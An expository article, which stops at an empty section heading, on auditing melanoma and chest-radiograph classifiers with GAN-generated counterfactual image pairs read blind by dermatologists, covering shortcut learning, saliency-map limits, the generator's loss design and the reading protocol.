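# Auditing medical image classifiers with physicians and generated counterfactual images

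## Why classifiers need auditing and what saliency maps leave out

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest radiograph or a photograph of a mole, and returns a probability that the patient has a given disease. Nearly all recent classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled images. Developers do not specify which visual features a network should use, and its output does not show which ones it uses. An audit systematically examines which features influence a classifier across many images. In one kind of audit, a generative model alters real images until the classifier's prediction changes, and physicians record the differences without knowing which version is which.

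DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this method to five classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The study appeared in final form as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), includes a revised account of the study alongside an earlier audit of chest radiograph classifiers.

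### From pixels to a decision

Older medical software was easier to explain. The M1000 ImageChecker, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998 for screening mammograms, searched for two patterns that its programmers had chosen: a cluster of at least three bright spots, which suggests tiny calcium deposits, and lines radiating from a common point, which suggest a mass. Developers sometimes described such rules in their applications for approval.

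A neural network has no such list. It passes the numbers that encode each pixel through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. Units in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges or colours, and units in later layers respond to combinations of these. The last layer outputs a probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections between layers so that this probability moves closer to the label on each training image. A network may contain millions of units, so inspecting them one at a time does not explain how it works.

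A classifier's probability becomes a decision only when it is compared with a threshold. Scanoma, a smartphone app that DeGrave and colleagues audited, gave one skin lesion an output of 0.82, which counts as malignant at a threshold of 0.50.

Thresholds can fail even when a classifier still ranks patients well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a classifier on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and then ran it on images from Stanford Hospital with the thresholds unchanged. Its sensitivity for edema (the share of true cases it flagged) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, but its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) stayed above 0.82. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher output than a randomly chosen image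 without it. It does not depend on the threshold, so it can stay high even when the classifier misses nearly every true case.

### Shortcuts, and the case of COVID-19

Training rewards a network only for matching the labels, so the network may come to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images for reasons unrelated to the disease. Known shortcuts look obvious in hindsight. Classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, relied on chest drains, which physicians insert after making the diagnosis. A skin cancer classifier approved for use in Europe responded to the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Other potential shortcuts may be invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts see no sign of it.

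The best worked-out example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest radiographs with very high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected the training data. In a 2021 study, which DeGrave reproduces in the dissertation, they built a dataset like those the groups had used. It combined 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 from the NIH with 408 from GitHub-COVID, an online collection of images from scientific articles and other web sources. Of those 408, 312 came from patients with COVID-19. Every positive image therefore came from GitHub-COVID and almost every negative image from the NIH, so a network could score nearly perfectly by recognising the source. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the Allen School, the university's computer science school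 (2021).

The team also assembled a second dataset, which they expected to have fewer problems. It held 96,270 negative images from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same region.

Networks trained on either dataset performed well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from the other dataset. The first network's AUC fell from 0.992 on its own sources to 0.76 on the Spanish images. The network trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on images from the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second about three fifths. The team checked for less worrying explanations, but simpler networks showed the same drop, and so did networks trained after the team had relabelled the Spanish data to count an image as positive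 only where a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

The team looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, overlays that show which regions of an image most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 would be expected. They also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows left over from published figures, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. Shoulder position seemed to matter too, since the shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the positive images and a little lower in the negative ones.

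The team confirmed the role of the side markers by swapping them between one positive and one negative radiograph. For the negative image, the classifier's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly one half. For the positive image, it fell much less, from above 99.99 percent to just under 99 percent, so the marker was not the only influence on the output. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's probability as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's probability as much. The effect also appeared in a random sample of 20 radiographs.

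The team cropped every image to its central 75 percent, which removed text near the edges, but the retrained networks did no better at outside hospitals. DeGrave attributes this to redundant shortcuts in the images, which let a network deprived of one use another. It helped more to train on a third dataset, whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. This dataset had about a twentieth as many images as the second, yet a network trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 for the network trained on the second. On new images from its own hospitals it scored 0.79, which is probably much closer than 0.99 to what such a network can really do.

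Testing at an outside hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. In both of the original datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive cases than of the negative ones, so a network that used sex as a clue would have kept some of its accuracy at the other site. The team showed that the same kind of network could learn to predict a patient's sex accurately from a radiograph, including at outside hospitals. The COVID-19 classifiers could therefore have used sex as a clue, but neither this result nor an AUC can establish whether they did.

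Several of the groups that built the original classifiers had published one to three saliency maps each and had noted no sign of shortcuts. Janizek told the Allen School, "Problems only become clear once you look at many images."

### What a saliency map can and cannot show

Saliency maps were well suited to the COVID-19 shortcuts because a letter in the corner of a radiograph occupies its own part of the image. Skin lesions are harder to interpret this way. Melanoma is the deadliest form of skin cancer, and several harmless growths resemble it, including ordinary moles (benign nevi), wart-like seborrheic keratoses and firm nodules called dermatofibromas. Classifiers that try to tell them apart use two kinds of image. Clinical photographs are taken with an ordinary digital camera and show the lesion in its surroundings, sometimes with clothing or pen marks in view. Dermoscopic images are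 taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the lesion and makes deeper layers of the skin visible. These images show fine patterns of pigment and have their own artefacts, such as ruler markings and dark corners.

DeGrave and colleagues began their melanoma audit with saliency maps, and they tried three methods in case one of them happened to work badly. Expected Gradients measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel, and averages that reaction while the image fades in from a series of baseline images. For pixel i of image x, the score is

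φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

where f is the classifier, x′ is a baseline image drawn at random, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over many such draws. KernelSHAP works by removal. It replaces blocks of 16 by 16 pixels with the image's mean colour, in many random combinations, and credits each block with its average contribution to the output, following a rule from game theory known as the Shapley value. Grad-CAM takes the activity of units in a late layer of the network, multiplies it by the output's sensitivity to each unit, and keeps the positive total at each location. Late layers retain only a coarse grid of positions, so Grad-CAM maps are blurry.

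DeGrave compares all three saliency methods with generated counterfactual images for three lesions, using one classifier modelled on the winner of a melanoma detection competition. From the saliency maps, the team learned only that the classifier might be responding to the lesion, and even that depended on the method. The counterfactual images were far more specific. The versions that the classifier scored as more malignant had darker pigment in all three cases, more colours in two, more redness in two and a blue-white veil in one. The comparison is an illustration rather than a measurement, since it rests on three examples judged by the team that built the counterfactual method.

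A saliency map assigns one number to each location. Darkness, variety of colour and a bluish veil can all occupy the same pixels, and the map highlights the same patch whichever of them affected the output. A pink tint across the whole photograph has no specific location for the map to highlight. The team also displayed absolute values, so the Expected Gradients and KernelSHAP maps did not distinguish regions that pushed the output towards malignant from regions that pushed it towards benign. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, Lee accepts that saliency maps are sufficient for many purposes and limits the objection to dermatology, where the relevant features overlap and differ in texture and tone.

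Even the location that a saliency map highlights can be hard to interpret. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the peak of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the region that radiologists had outlined. For the better of their two classifiers, it did in 57.5 percent of cases, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists who marked the same findings. When the peak falls outside the region, the map may misrepresent the classifier, or it may be accurate and the classifier may rely on something other than the disease. DeGrave favours the second explanation for COVID-19 and has some evidence for it. In 100 radiographs, masking the 10 percent of pixels that Expected Gradients ranked highest changed the output more than masking random pixels did.

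Even when a heatmap highlights the lesion, it doesn't establish what the classifier relied on. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that overlap between a heatmap and a lesion measures agreement with someone's outline of the lesion, and that a classifier may use evidence both inside and outside that outline. The paper gives the example of a widely used set of brain tumour images in which non-tumour information is enough to predict the tumour type.

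A plausible saliency map is also not a reliable sign that the classifier is correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct flags from false ones. At the training hospital, it did no better than chance for their convolutional network (an AUC of 0.484), while the distance between the network's output and the threshold reached 0.646. This result counts more against using a map as an alarm for a single patient than against using hundreds of maps to look for patterns.

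### Counterfactual images and the physician's part

A counterfactual image helps answer a different question, which DeGrave words as "what realistic alterations elicit a different prediction from the AI?" It is an altered version of a real image, called the reference image. It has to resemble the reference closely enough for comparison, look like a real photograph, and get a different output from the classifier. For the lesion that Scanoma scored at 0.82, a generative model trained against that classifier produced a counterfactual pair, with one version scoring 0.08 and the other 0.94. The benign version had lighter pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin, so both features may have affected the output.

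A counterfactual image must differ from the original in realistic, visible ways. This distinguishes it from an adversarial example, in which tiny pixel changes flip the classifier's output but are invisible to a person. An adversarial example exposes a weakness in the classifier but gives a physician nothing to describe. A counterfactual image must also resemble the original, so a photograph of another patient with the opposite diagnosis would not work. The two photographs would differ in body site, lighting, camera and much else, with no way to tell which difference affected the classifier's output.

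It also matters whether the generated images are tied to a particular classifier. In the COVID-19 study, the team trained a generative model called a CycleGAN to turn negative radiographs into positive-looking ones and back, without reference to the classifier. Its alterations therefore showed how the two collections of images differed, including differences that may not have affected the classifier. The alterations did include most of what the classifier used, since its AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14 on the altered images, meaning it ranked most of them the wrong way round.

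A counterfactual image shows how the classifier's output would change if the image looked different, but it does not support causal claims about the disease. If lightening a lesion in a photograph changes the output from malignant to benign, the lesion on the patient's skin is unchanged, and being pale would not make a melanoma benign.

The generator can produce a change that alters the classifier's output, but physicians are needed to identify the change and judge whether it makes medical sense. A dermatologist who sees brown spots appear on the skin around a lesion can recognise possible sun damage, which is a risk factor for melanoma even though no established diagnostic guideline lists such spots. They can also see that a pink cast over a whole photograph probably comes from the lighting or the camera. A programmer comparing pixel values would find only that the colours had changed in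 both cases.

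## How the generator makes a benign and a malignant version of one image

To make a counterfactual pair, a generative model redraws a real image so that the classifier's output moves to a chosen target. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, introduced the method that DeGrave's team adapted. They compared it to a "tuning knob". Raising the target in steps from 0 to 1 produces a series of images in which the features the classifier associates with the disease become more pronounced.

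They tested it on faces and chest radiographs. One of their classifiers detected cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the average heart size in the generated radiographs rose with the target output. They had given the generative model no information about heart size, so the method had recovered a sign that radiologists know to be correct. For the melanoma audit, the team kept the general design but rebuilt the network that draws the images, changed what a second network receives as input, and lowered one important setting.

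### Generator, discriminator and target

The generator is a neural network that takes an image and returns another of the same size. It is one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The other half, the discriminator, takes an image and returns a score. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to score real photographs high and generated images low, and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. The generated images gradually come to look like photographs without anyone having to define what makes a photograph look real.

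The classifier under audit is a third network. Its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, stay fixed throughout. For each generated image, it supplies an output and information about which pixel changes would raise or lower that output.

The team divided the classifier's output range into ten equal bins, numbered 0 to 9, and gave the generator a bin number along with each image. The target output is the middle of the bin, which is 0.05 for bin 0 and 0.95 for bin 9. The team trained the generator on all ten bins but used only bins 0 and 9 for the audit, which were the most likely to produce clearly benign and clearly malignant outputs.

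The generator's images must look real, the classifier must give them roughly the target output, and the generator must be able to convert them back into the original. This last requirement keeps both versions based on the same lesion. If the generator swapped a mole for a different one, the new image would contain too little information to recover the original.

Scanoma's score of 0.82 for the lesion falls in bin 8. When given the photograph and bin 0, the generator produced the paler version, which scored 0.08. When given the photograph and bin 9, it produced the version that scored 0.94. Both scores fell in the intended bins, on opposite sides of the 0.50 threshold, though neither matched its target exactly. If given the benign version and bin 8, the generator should return something close to the original photograph.

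### The loss

Training combines the three demands into one number, the loss, and adjusts the generator's weights in whatever direction lowers it. DeGrave writes the generator's loss as a weighted sum:

L_G = λ_GAN · L_GAN + λ_rec · L_rec + λ_f · L_f

L_GAN measures realism, L_rec measures how well the generator can recover the original, and L_f measures the distance from the target output. Each λ is a fixed number that sets how much its term counts. The terms are:

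L_GAN = −E[ D(G(X, C)) ]

L_rec = E[ ‖X − G(X, b(f(X)))‖₁ + ‖X − G(G(X, C), b(f(X)))‖₁ ]

L_f = E[ D_KL( b̃(C) ‖ f(G(X, C)) ) ]

X is a random image from the training set, C is a random bin number from 0 to 9, and E is the average over draws of X and C. The generator G produces the altered image G(X, C), the discriminator D gives its realism score D(G(X, C)), and the classifier f gives the output f(G(X, C)). The function b converts a classifier output into its bin number, and b̃ converts a bin number into the middle of that bin. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute pixel-by-pixel differences between two images. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probabilities.

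The minus sign in L_GAN means that a higher realism score lowers the loss.

L_rec has two parts. In the first, the generator receives an image and the bin it is already in, and the loss rises if the output differs from that image. In the second, the generator alters the image to suit bin C, then receives the altered image and the original bin, and the loss rises with every pixel that differs from the original image.

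L_f compares the target p with the classifier's output q using the divergence p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when the two are equal. In the Scanoma example, the unaltered photograph at 0.82 has a divergence of 1.44 from the benign target of 0.05. The benign version, at 0.08, has a divergence of about 0.007, so further changes to the image can reduce this term very little.

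The discriminator has a loss of its own:

L_D = −λ_GAN · E[ min(0, −1 + D(X)) + min(0, −1 − D(G(X, C))) ]

Lowering this loss pushes the scores of real images up and those of generated images down. A real image stops adding to the loss once its score reaches 1, and a generated image does so once its score falls to −1.

### Why the reconstruction weight fell from 100 to 3

Singla and colleagues set λ_GAN and λ_f to 1 and λ_rec to 100. The melanoma team kept the first two values but found that, with λ_rec at 100, the most benign and most malignant versions of a lesion looked nearly the same to a person. They lowered λ_rec through 30 and 10 to 3, where the changes were visible and the images still resembled the original lesion. They chose 3 by eye, using randomly chosen images generated for one classifier, ModelDerm, and then used the same weights for every classifier.

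The round trip probably explains why the changes at 100 are faint. Slight changes are easy to undo, so a heavy penalty on imperfect recovery favours the smallest change that still changes the classifier's output, and the resulting image is close to an adversarial example.

Lowering the weight is also risky, because the generator may replace the subject of an image instead of altering it. In the original experiments on faces, Singla and colleagues trained generators for a classifier of young and old faces, and used face recognition software to check whether each altered face still belonged to the same person. With λ_rec at 100, 72.2 percent of faces passed. At 10, 88.8 percent passed, but only 5.5 percent did at 1, and none did at 0. The melanoma team's value lies between 1 and 10, but their generator has a different architecture and works on larger images of a different kind, so the face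 results do not imply that it replaced lesions.

The new architecture resembles a CycleGAN, the kind of generative model the team had used on COVID-19 radiographs. In DeGrave's side-by-side examples, it reproduces individual hairs that the old architecture lost, and it doesn't add the straight-line artefacts that the old one sometimes did. Fine detail matters in an audit because a classifier may respond to it, and auditors can't use counterfactual pairs to find out that a classifier uses hair if the generator can't draw it.

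The team also measured realism with the kernel inception distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from generated and real images. A value of zero would mean no measurable difference. Their ten generators scored between 0.0088 and 0.0236. These scores are useful for comparing generators, but they are little help in judging whether a dermatologist would notice anything odd in a particular image.

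### The discriminator and the red dot

The team's most important correction was to the discriminator. In the original method, the discriminator received both the image and the target bin, and learned to distinguish images generated for that bin from real images that the classifier had placed in it.

This arrangement wrongly rewards the generator for adding features that are common in real images with high outputs, whether or not the classifier responds to them. If these images often contain ruler markings, for example, adding ruler markings to an image generated for bin 9 improves its realism score.

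In the corrected version, the discriminator receives only the image, and training compares generated images with real images of every kind. The adversarial loss therefore no longer favours resemblance to malignant images in particular, and L_f becomes the only term that pushes an image towards its target.

To demonstrate the difference, the team trained a new classifier to separate melanomas from lookalikes in dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images. None of those images had a red dot in the corner, so the classifier had no basis for using one. The team then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generators' training data, which made the dot a perfect predictor of melanoma there. They trained one generator with each kind of discriminator.

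With the original discriminator, the generator changed the dot between the benign and malignant versions. Anyone inspecting those pairs would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on red dots. The generator did not change the dot when paired with the new discriminator.

The first of these results is stronger, because a single clear failure is enough to show that the original method can alter a feature the classifier does not use. It also shows that the worry about the old discriminator was not just theoretical. The new discriminator's success is encouraging but much narrower, since DeGrave shows example images and does not report how often the dot changed across the dataset. The premise that the classifier ignored the dot is also an inference from its training data. Networks can react to things they have never encountered, and the team could have checked by pasting the dot onto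 images and reading the classifier's output.

A red dot is also an unusually easy feature for the generator to leave alone, because it sits in a corner, overlaps nothing, and has no natural connection with the appearance of a lesion. But every melanoma in the doctored data had a dot, so an image that looked like a melanoma but lacked one was unrealistic by the standard of that data. If the new discriminator were good enough, it could have learned this and rewarded the generator for adding the dot. Evidently that didn't happen, perhaps because melanomas and their lookalikes are hard to tell apart. The result might be different for a feature that accompanies something easier to recognize.

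### Does every visible difference matter to the classifier?

In the dissertation, DeGrave claims that with the corrected method, each attribute that differs within a counterfactual pair "is indeed important for the AI classifier's predictions". If so, a physician could identify the classifier's criteria directly from the images. Elsewhere in the same chapter, DeGrave writes more carefully that the inference holds provided all the differences push the output in the desired direction, which the loss does not guarantee.

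Suppose a classifier responds to pigment but not to hair. The generator darkens a lesion and removes the surrounding hair, which raises the classifier's output from 0.08 to 0.94. Darkening the lesion alone would have had the same effect. L_f depends only on the final output, so removing the hair doesn't affect it. L_rec doesn't penalise the removal as long as the generator can restore the hair when it converts the image back. L_GAN may even improve if the hairless image looks more like a real photograph.

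In this example, hair is a passenger attribute, meaning that it changes along with others in a counterfactual image but does not itself affect the classifier's output. Passengers are possible because the classifier returns one number for a whole image. When several attributes change at once, that number reflects their combined effect but not how much each one contributed. A change in one attribute could also work against the target. If the classifier treated hair as a mild sign of malignancy, removing it would slightly lower the output, but a large enough change in pigment would still raise the output to 0.94.

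The loss also contains no direct penalty for changing the image too much. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes counterfactual methods in general as constructing "a minimally changed counterfactual". Progressive Exaggeration only approximates this. One part of L_rec checks what happens when no alteration is due, and the other checks whether the generator can undo an alteration. Neither compares the altered image with the original. A tint that the generator can add and then remove therefore increases L_rec very little, however visible it is.

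The new discriminator removes one source of passengers, the reward for looking like the target class, but another remains because features occur together in real photographs. For example, brown spots and small visible blood vessels both tend to appear on sun-damaged skin. If a classifier responds only to the spots, a generator that adds only spots may produce skin that looks slightly wrong, which the discriminator will score lower. Adding the vessels too makes the skin more convincing. This can happen even when the discriminator has no information about the diagnosis.

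Face images give an example of correlated features. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) examines images from an earlier method called ACE, which altered faces until a classifier's output changed from "young" to "old". Some of the women acquired dark patches on their chins. The paper treats these patches as an artefact of the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. This is plausible, but the images alone cannot establish it. An age classifier trained on such data might have learned to treat a dark chin as a sign of age, in which case the patches would be a real and useful finding about the classifier. Testing this would require adding a patch to an otherwise unchanged face and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

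An experiment by Singla and colleagues gives some idea of how often an unrelated attribute can change. They trained one smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male, and another on data balanced by gender. For each classifier, they generated smiling and unsmiling versions of the same faces and used a separate network to detect whether the apparent gender had changed.

| Target of the altered image | Gender changed, biased classifier | Gender changed, balanced classifier |
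|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 12% | 7% |
| Not smiling | 35% | 8% |

The method clearly picked up the bias, especially in the unsmiling versions. But gender also changed in 7 or 8 percent of the images for the balanced classifier, which had no obvious reason to use it. Some of those cases may be mistakes by the network that judged gender, and in others the generator may have changed gender even though the classifier didn't use it. An auditor with only the balanced classifier would have found a low but steady rate of gender changes and had no baseline to compare it with. This experiment used the original discriminator, and the corrected one might do better. Repeating the experiment with the corrected discriminator would be a more demanding test than the red dot, since gender affects the whole face.

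*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to most methods that draw counterfactual images with a separate generative model. It argues that these methods neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundary, and so do not really explain the classifier. Its alternative works in the classifier's feature space, the set of numbers that the classifier's layers compute from an image, and translates positions in that space back into pictures. The objection is weaker against Progressive Exaggeration than against a CycleGAN trained without any classifier, because L_f ties every training step to the classifier's output. It is a fair objection to L_GAN, because the discriminator learns what a realistic image looks like entirely from the photographs.

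The method can also miss attributes that do matter. *DISSECT* (2021) compares its own method with Progressive Exaggeration and notes that the latter finds only one way to change the classifier's answer. If either darker pigment or a pink tint would make a classifier call a lesion malignant, a generator can meet its target by always darkening the pigment and never adding the tint. DeGrave also acknowledges that CycleGAN-type generators struggle with large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter a lesion's size even if the classifier responds to size. Such tendencies also affect how often each attribute appears in an audit.

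When an attribute differs between the two versions, there is therefore good reason to suspect that it matters to the classifier, and the corrected discriminator strengthens that reason. Confirming this requires changing the attribute by itself. StylEx, another generative method, is designed to change one attribute at a time. The melanoma team also tested one of their findings, the pink tint, by shifting the colour of real photographs.

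### Why readers compare two generated versions

The team had physicians compare two generated images, the benign version and the malignant version, rather than the real photograph and one altered version.

A generator leaves its own traces on every image it produces. It may soften fine texture or shift the colours a little, whichever bin it receives. Singla and colleagues found that their generator preserved the size and shape of the lungs in radiographs but had trouble with the collar bones and breast tissue. If a reader compared a generated radiograph with the original, a blurred collar bone would look like a change that affected the classifier. Two generated versions would both have the blur, so a reader comparing them would not record it as a difference.

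Using two generated images probably helps with blinding as well. If one image in each pair were the real photograph, a reader who learned to recognise it could start to guess which image was which. Two generated images also give a wider contrast. For the Scanoma lesion, they differ by 0.86 in output, while the original and the malignant version differ by only 0.12, and a reader might struggle to see any difference between those two.

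Comparing the two versions cancels only the traces they share. The Scanoma photograph began at 0.82, so the generator had to move the score much further to reach the benign target than the malignant one. If larger alterations leave more blur or odd colours, the benign version will show more of them, and a reader may record them as a difference. Passenger attributes do not cancel either, since by definition they differ between the two versions.

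### Access to the classifier and the cost of training

To adjust the generator, the training program needs the gradient of the classifier's output, which describes how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Calculating the gradient normally requires the classifier's full design and weights, although Singla and colleagues call the classifier a black box. For the melanoma audit, the developers of several other prominent classifiers declined to share their weights, so the audit team had to leave those classifiers out.

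The makers of the two phone apps had not published their models, but an app that runs its classifier on the phone must include the model. The team extracted the file containing the network's design and weights from Scanoma's Android installation file and converted it to PyTorch, which they used for all their analyses. Scanoma's developers had rounded the network's numbers to make it run faster on a phone. Rounding interferes with gradients because a rounded value changes only in jumps, so a tiny change in a pixel usually has no effect. The team therefore used a standard technique that imitates the rounding but still provides usable gradients. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt model's outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the original.

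The team extracted Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), the other app, in the same way, and the rebuilt network matched the original exactly. However, they prepared the images differently. The app has the user draw a box around the lesion and then stretches the contents into a square, while the team cropped a square from the centre of each image, as they did for the other classifiers. When they used the app's stretching instead, the outputs had a correlation of 0.92 with those from the cropped images. The audit therefore describes the network inside the app more closely than the app as people use it.

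The other three classifiers required varying amounts of work:

- DeepDerm, a published reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, already ran in PyTorch and needed no conversion.
- ModelDerm adjusts the contrast of each image in a way that blocks useful gradients, so the team substituted a close approximation. The outputs had a correlation of 0.96 with the original's. This was the 2018 version, because its developers would not release the weights of a later, commercial one.
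- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller stand-in for the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. The winning entry combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped and rotated copies of the image, which makes 720 evaluations for one prediction. The team trained three networks of the same family instead. Their AUC in cross-validation was 0.966, against 0.985 for the winner.

The SIIM-ISIC findings apply to a classifier that the team built to resemble the winner. The findings for the other classifiers apply to their real weights, with small differences in how images are fed to the networks.

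A generator works only for the classifier it was trained with, so the team needed separate generators for each of the five classifiers. They trained two for each, one on 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and one on 889 clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, which is drawn from online dermatology atlases. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, with more complex classifiers taking longer. Training all ten on one card would have taken between ten weeks and ten months. Newer hardware would shorten this considerably, but a developer who updates an app's classifier would still need a new generator to audit the new version. The small number of clinical photographs is encouraging for other fields of medicine, where large image collections are often hard to get. To compensate for having so few, the team trained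 on the 889 photographs for about 10,000 passes, with random cropping and brightness changes to add variety.

The team released the weights of all ten generators and of their SIIM-ISIC classifier as *Dermatology AI audit* (2023). Other researchers can use them to produce new counterfactual pairs without repeating the training. Researchers would have to extract the two apps' classifiers themselves, because the team had no right to redistribute them.

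A generator's training starts from random weights, so a second run could produce different alterations. To check this, the team independently trained three generators for Scanoma on the same images. In the examples DeGrave shows, the same attributes separated the benign and malignant versions each time: redness of the surrounding skin in one lesion, darker pigment in another and a greater number of colours in a third. The team therefore used one generator for each combination of classifier and image collection. The check makes it unlikely that these attributes were accidents of one training run. It cannot rule out attributes that change only because they occur alongside others in the photographs, since every generator learns from the same photographs.

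## How physicians turn image pairs into a list of attributes

The trained generators could produce a benign and a malignant version of any image in the two collections. For the melanoma audit, two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, looked at the pairs and described what had changed. Both co-authored the study, and Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) names one of them, Roxana Daneshjou, as a senior co-author. They knew what kinds of flaw the team was looking for, so the audit depended on a protocol that kept their expectations out of the data as far as possible.

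### Which pairs reached the readers

The team screened the pairs before anyone described them. The generators sometimes failed to produce the intended scores, so the team kept a pair only if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, for example, a pair scoring 0.60 and 0.95 would be dropped because both versions count as malignant, so the differences between them did not change the diagnosis. The rule ignores the size of the change, so a pair scoring 0.45 and 0.55 would pass. Such pairs were probably uncommon, since the generators were meant to produce extreme scores.

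Two dermatologists then independently inspected each remaining image for artefacts, such as the marks resembling water droplets that some GANs leave, and the team dropped the image if either objected. An obvious smear can distract a reader from subtler changes. But this check can also remove evidence, since the classifier may have responded to an odd-looking texture.

The team also wanted to use the same lesions for every classifier. They kept a reference image only if its pairs passed both checks for all five classifiers, so one bad image out of ten excluded a lesion. This left 92 clinical photographs. The team selected 100 dermoscopic images to have a similar number.

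Using the same lesions for all five classifiers makes them easier to compare. If one classifier's images included more hairy skin, the readers would probably record changes in hair more often for that classifier, even if all five responded to hair the same way.

This leaves a small and selected sample of 92 photographs, about a tenth of the 889 in the clinical collection. If the team screened all 889, the low yield doesn't mean the individual generators did badly. If a photograph has an independent 63 percent chance of passing for each of the five classifiers, it has only about a 10 percent chance of passing for all of them.

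The screen kept only lesions that every generator handled well, so the weakest generator had the most influence over which ones remained. If the generators did poorly on thick hair, or on lesions partly hidden by a ruler, the audit would contain few such images, and attributes that matter mainly in them would look rare. Some skin tones could also be underrepresented, because the clinical collection includes a variety of skin tones but the screen did nothing to preserve the mix. Comparing the kept photographs with the rejected ones would show whether the screen skewed the sample in these ways.

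### Hiding the classifier's answer

The readers viewed the pairs in a web app, which labelled the two versions A and B. The benign version appeared on the left or right at random, with the malignant version on the other side. The team also shuffled the order of the pairs, mixing the lesions and classifiers together.

A dermatologist who knows which version the classifier called malignant will tend to look there for signs of melanoma, and may well find some. Hiding the label guards against this. Random placement also keeps simple habits from favoring either version. If a dermatologist notices more in whichever image is on the left, about half of the extra records will go to the benign version and half to the malignant one.

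Shuffling pairs from different classifiers makes it harder for readers to anticipate a classifier's patterns. After forty pairs in a row from one classifier, most of them with a darker malignant version, a reader would start to expect the next malignant version to be darker too. Shuffling also spreads the effects of fatigue and practice roughly evenly across the classifiers.

Each reader saw the same lesion five times, once for each classifier, and might have remembered what had changed before. Shuffling also could not have fully blinded the readers, because dermatologists associate darker pigment and more colours with melanoma, as did most of the classifiers. A reader could therefore often guess which version was which.

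### The first question and Cohen's kappa

For each pair of images, the readers first answered the question "Which image appears most likely to represent a melanoma?" The answer shows whether the changes that shifted the classifier's output also shifted a dermatologist's general impression in the same direction. It cannot be right or wrong in the usual sense, because neither image is a photograph of a real lesion with a diagnosis.

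The team measured the agreement between each reader and each classifier with Cohen's kappa, written κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. McHugh, in an article on agreement between raters, traces the correction for chance to Jacob Cohen's observation that people sometimes agree even when they do not know the answer. A plain percentage of agreement includes those chance matches.

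In this audit, the malignant version is on the left in about half of the pairs, so a reader who guesses or always picks the left image will match the classifier on about half of them. With chance agreement p_e at 0.5, the kappa formula reduces to 2p_o − 1. A reader who agrees with the classifier on 80 of 100 pairs gets a kappa of 0.6, while agreement on 50 pairs gives 0 and agreement on 30 gives −0.4. A clearly negative kappa means that the reader and the classifier tend to pick opposite images, which happened with one of the five classifiers on dermoscopic images.

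Kappa can be much lower than the percentage agreement when the recorded feature is rare. In an invented example, two readers each record a change in scale (flaking skin) in 10 of 100 pairs, but only 4 of those pairs are the same. They agree on 88 pairs, but in 84 of those neither reader recorded a change. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is only 0.33. The team reported kappa for the melanoma question and charted the two readers' records side by side for the attributes.

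A high kappa suggests that the generator made changes a dermatologist would also find suspicious. It is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate, because the same dark but harmless mole can mislead both the classifier and a dermatologist.

Putting this question first may also have affected the answers to the next one. A reader who has just chosen image A as more likely to be melanoma may look for features that justify the choice. When the reader's choice matches the classifier's, this brings back some of the bias that hiding the label was meant to remove. The team could have avoided this by asking the two questions in separate sessions, but each reader would have had to look at every pair twice.

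### From free text to a list

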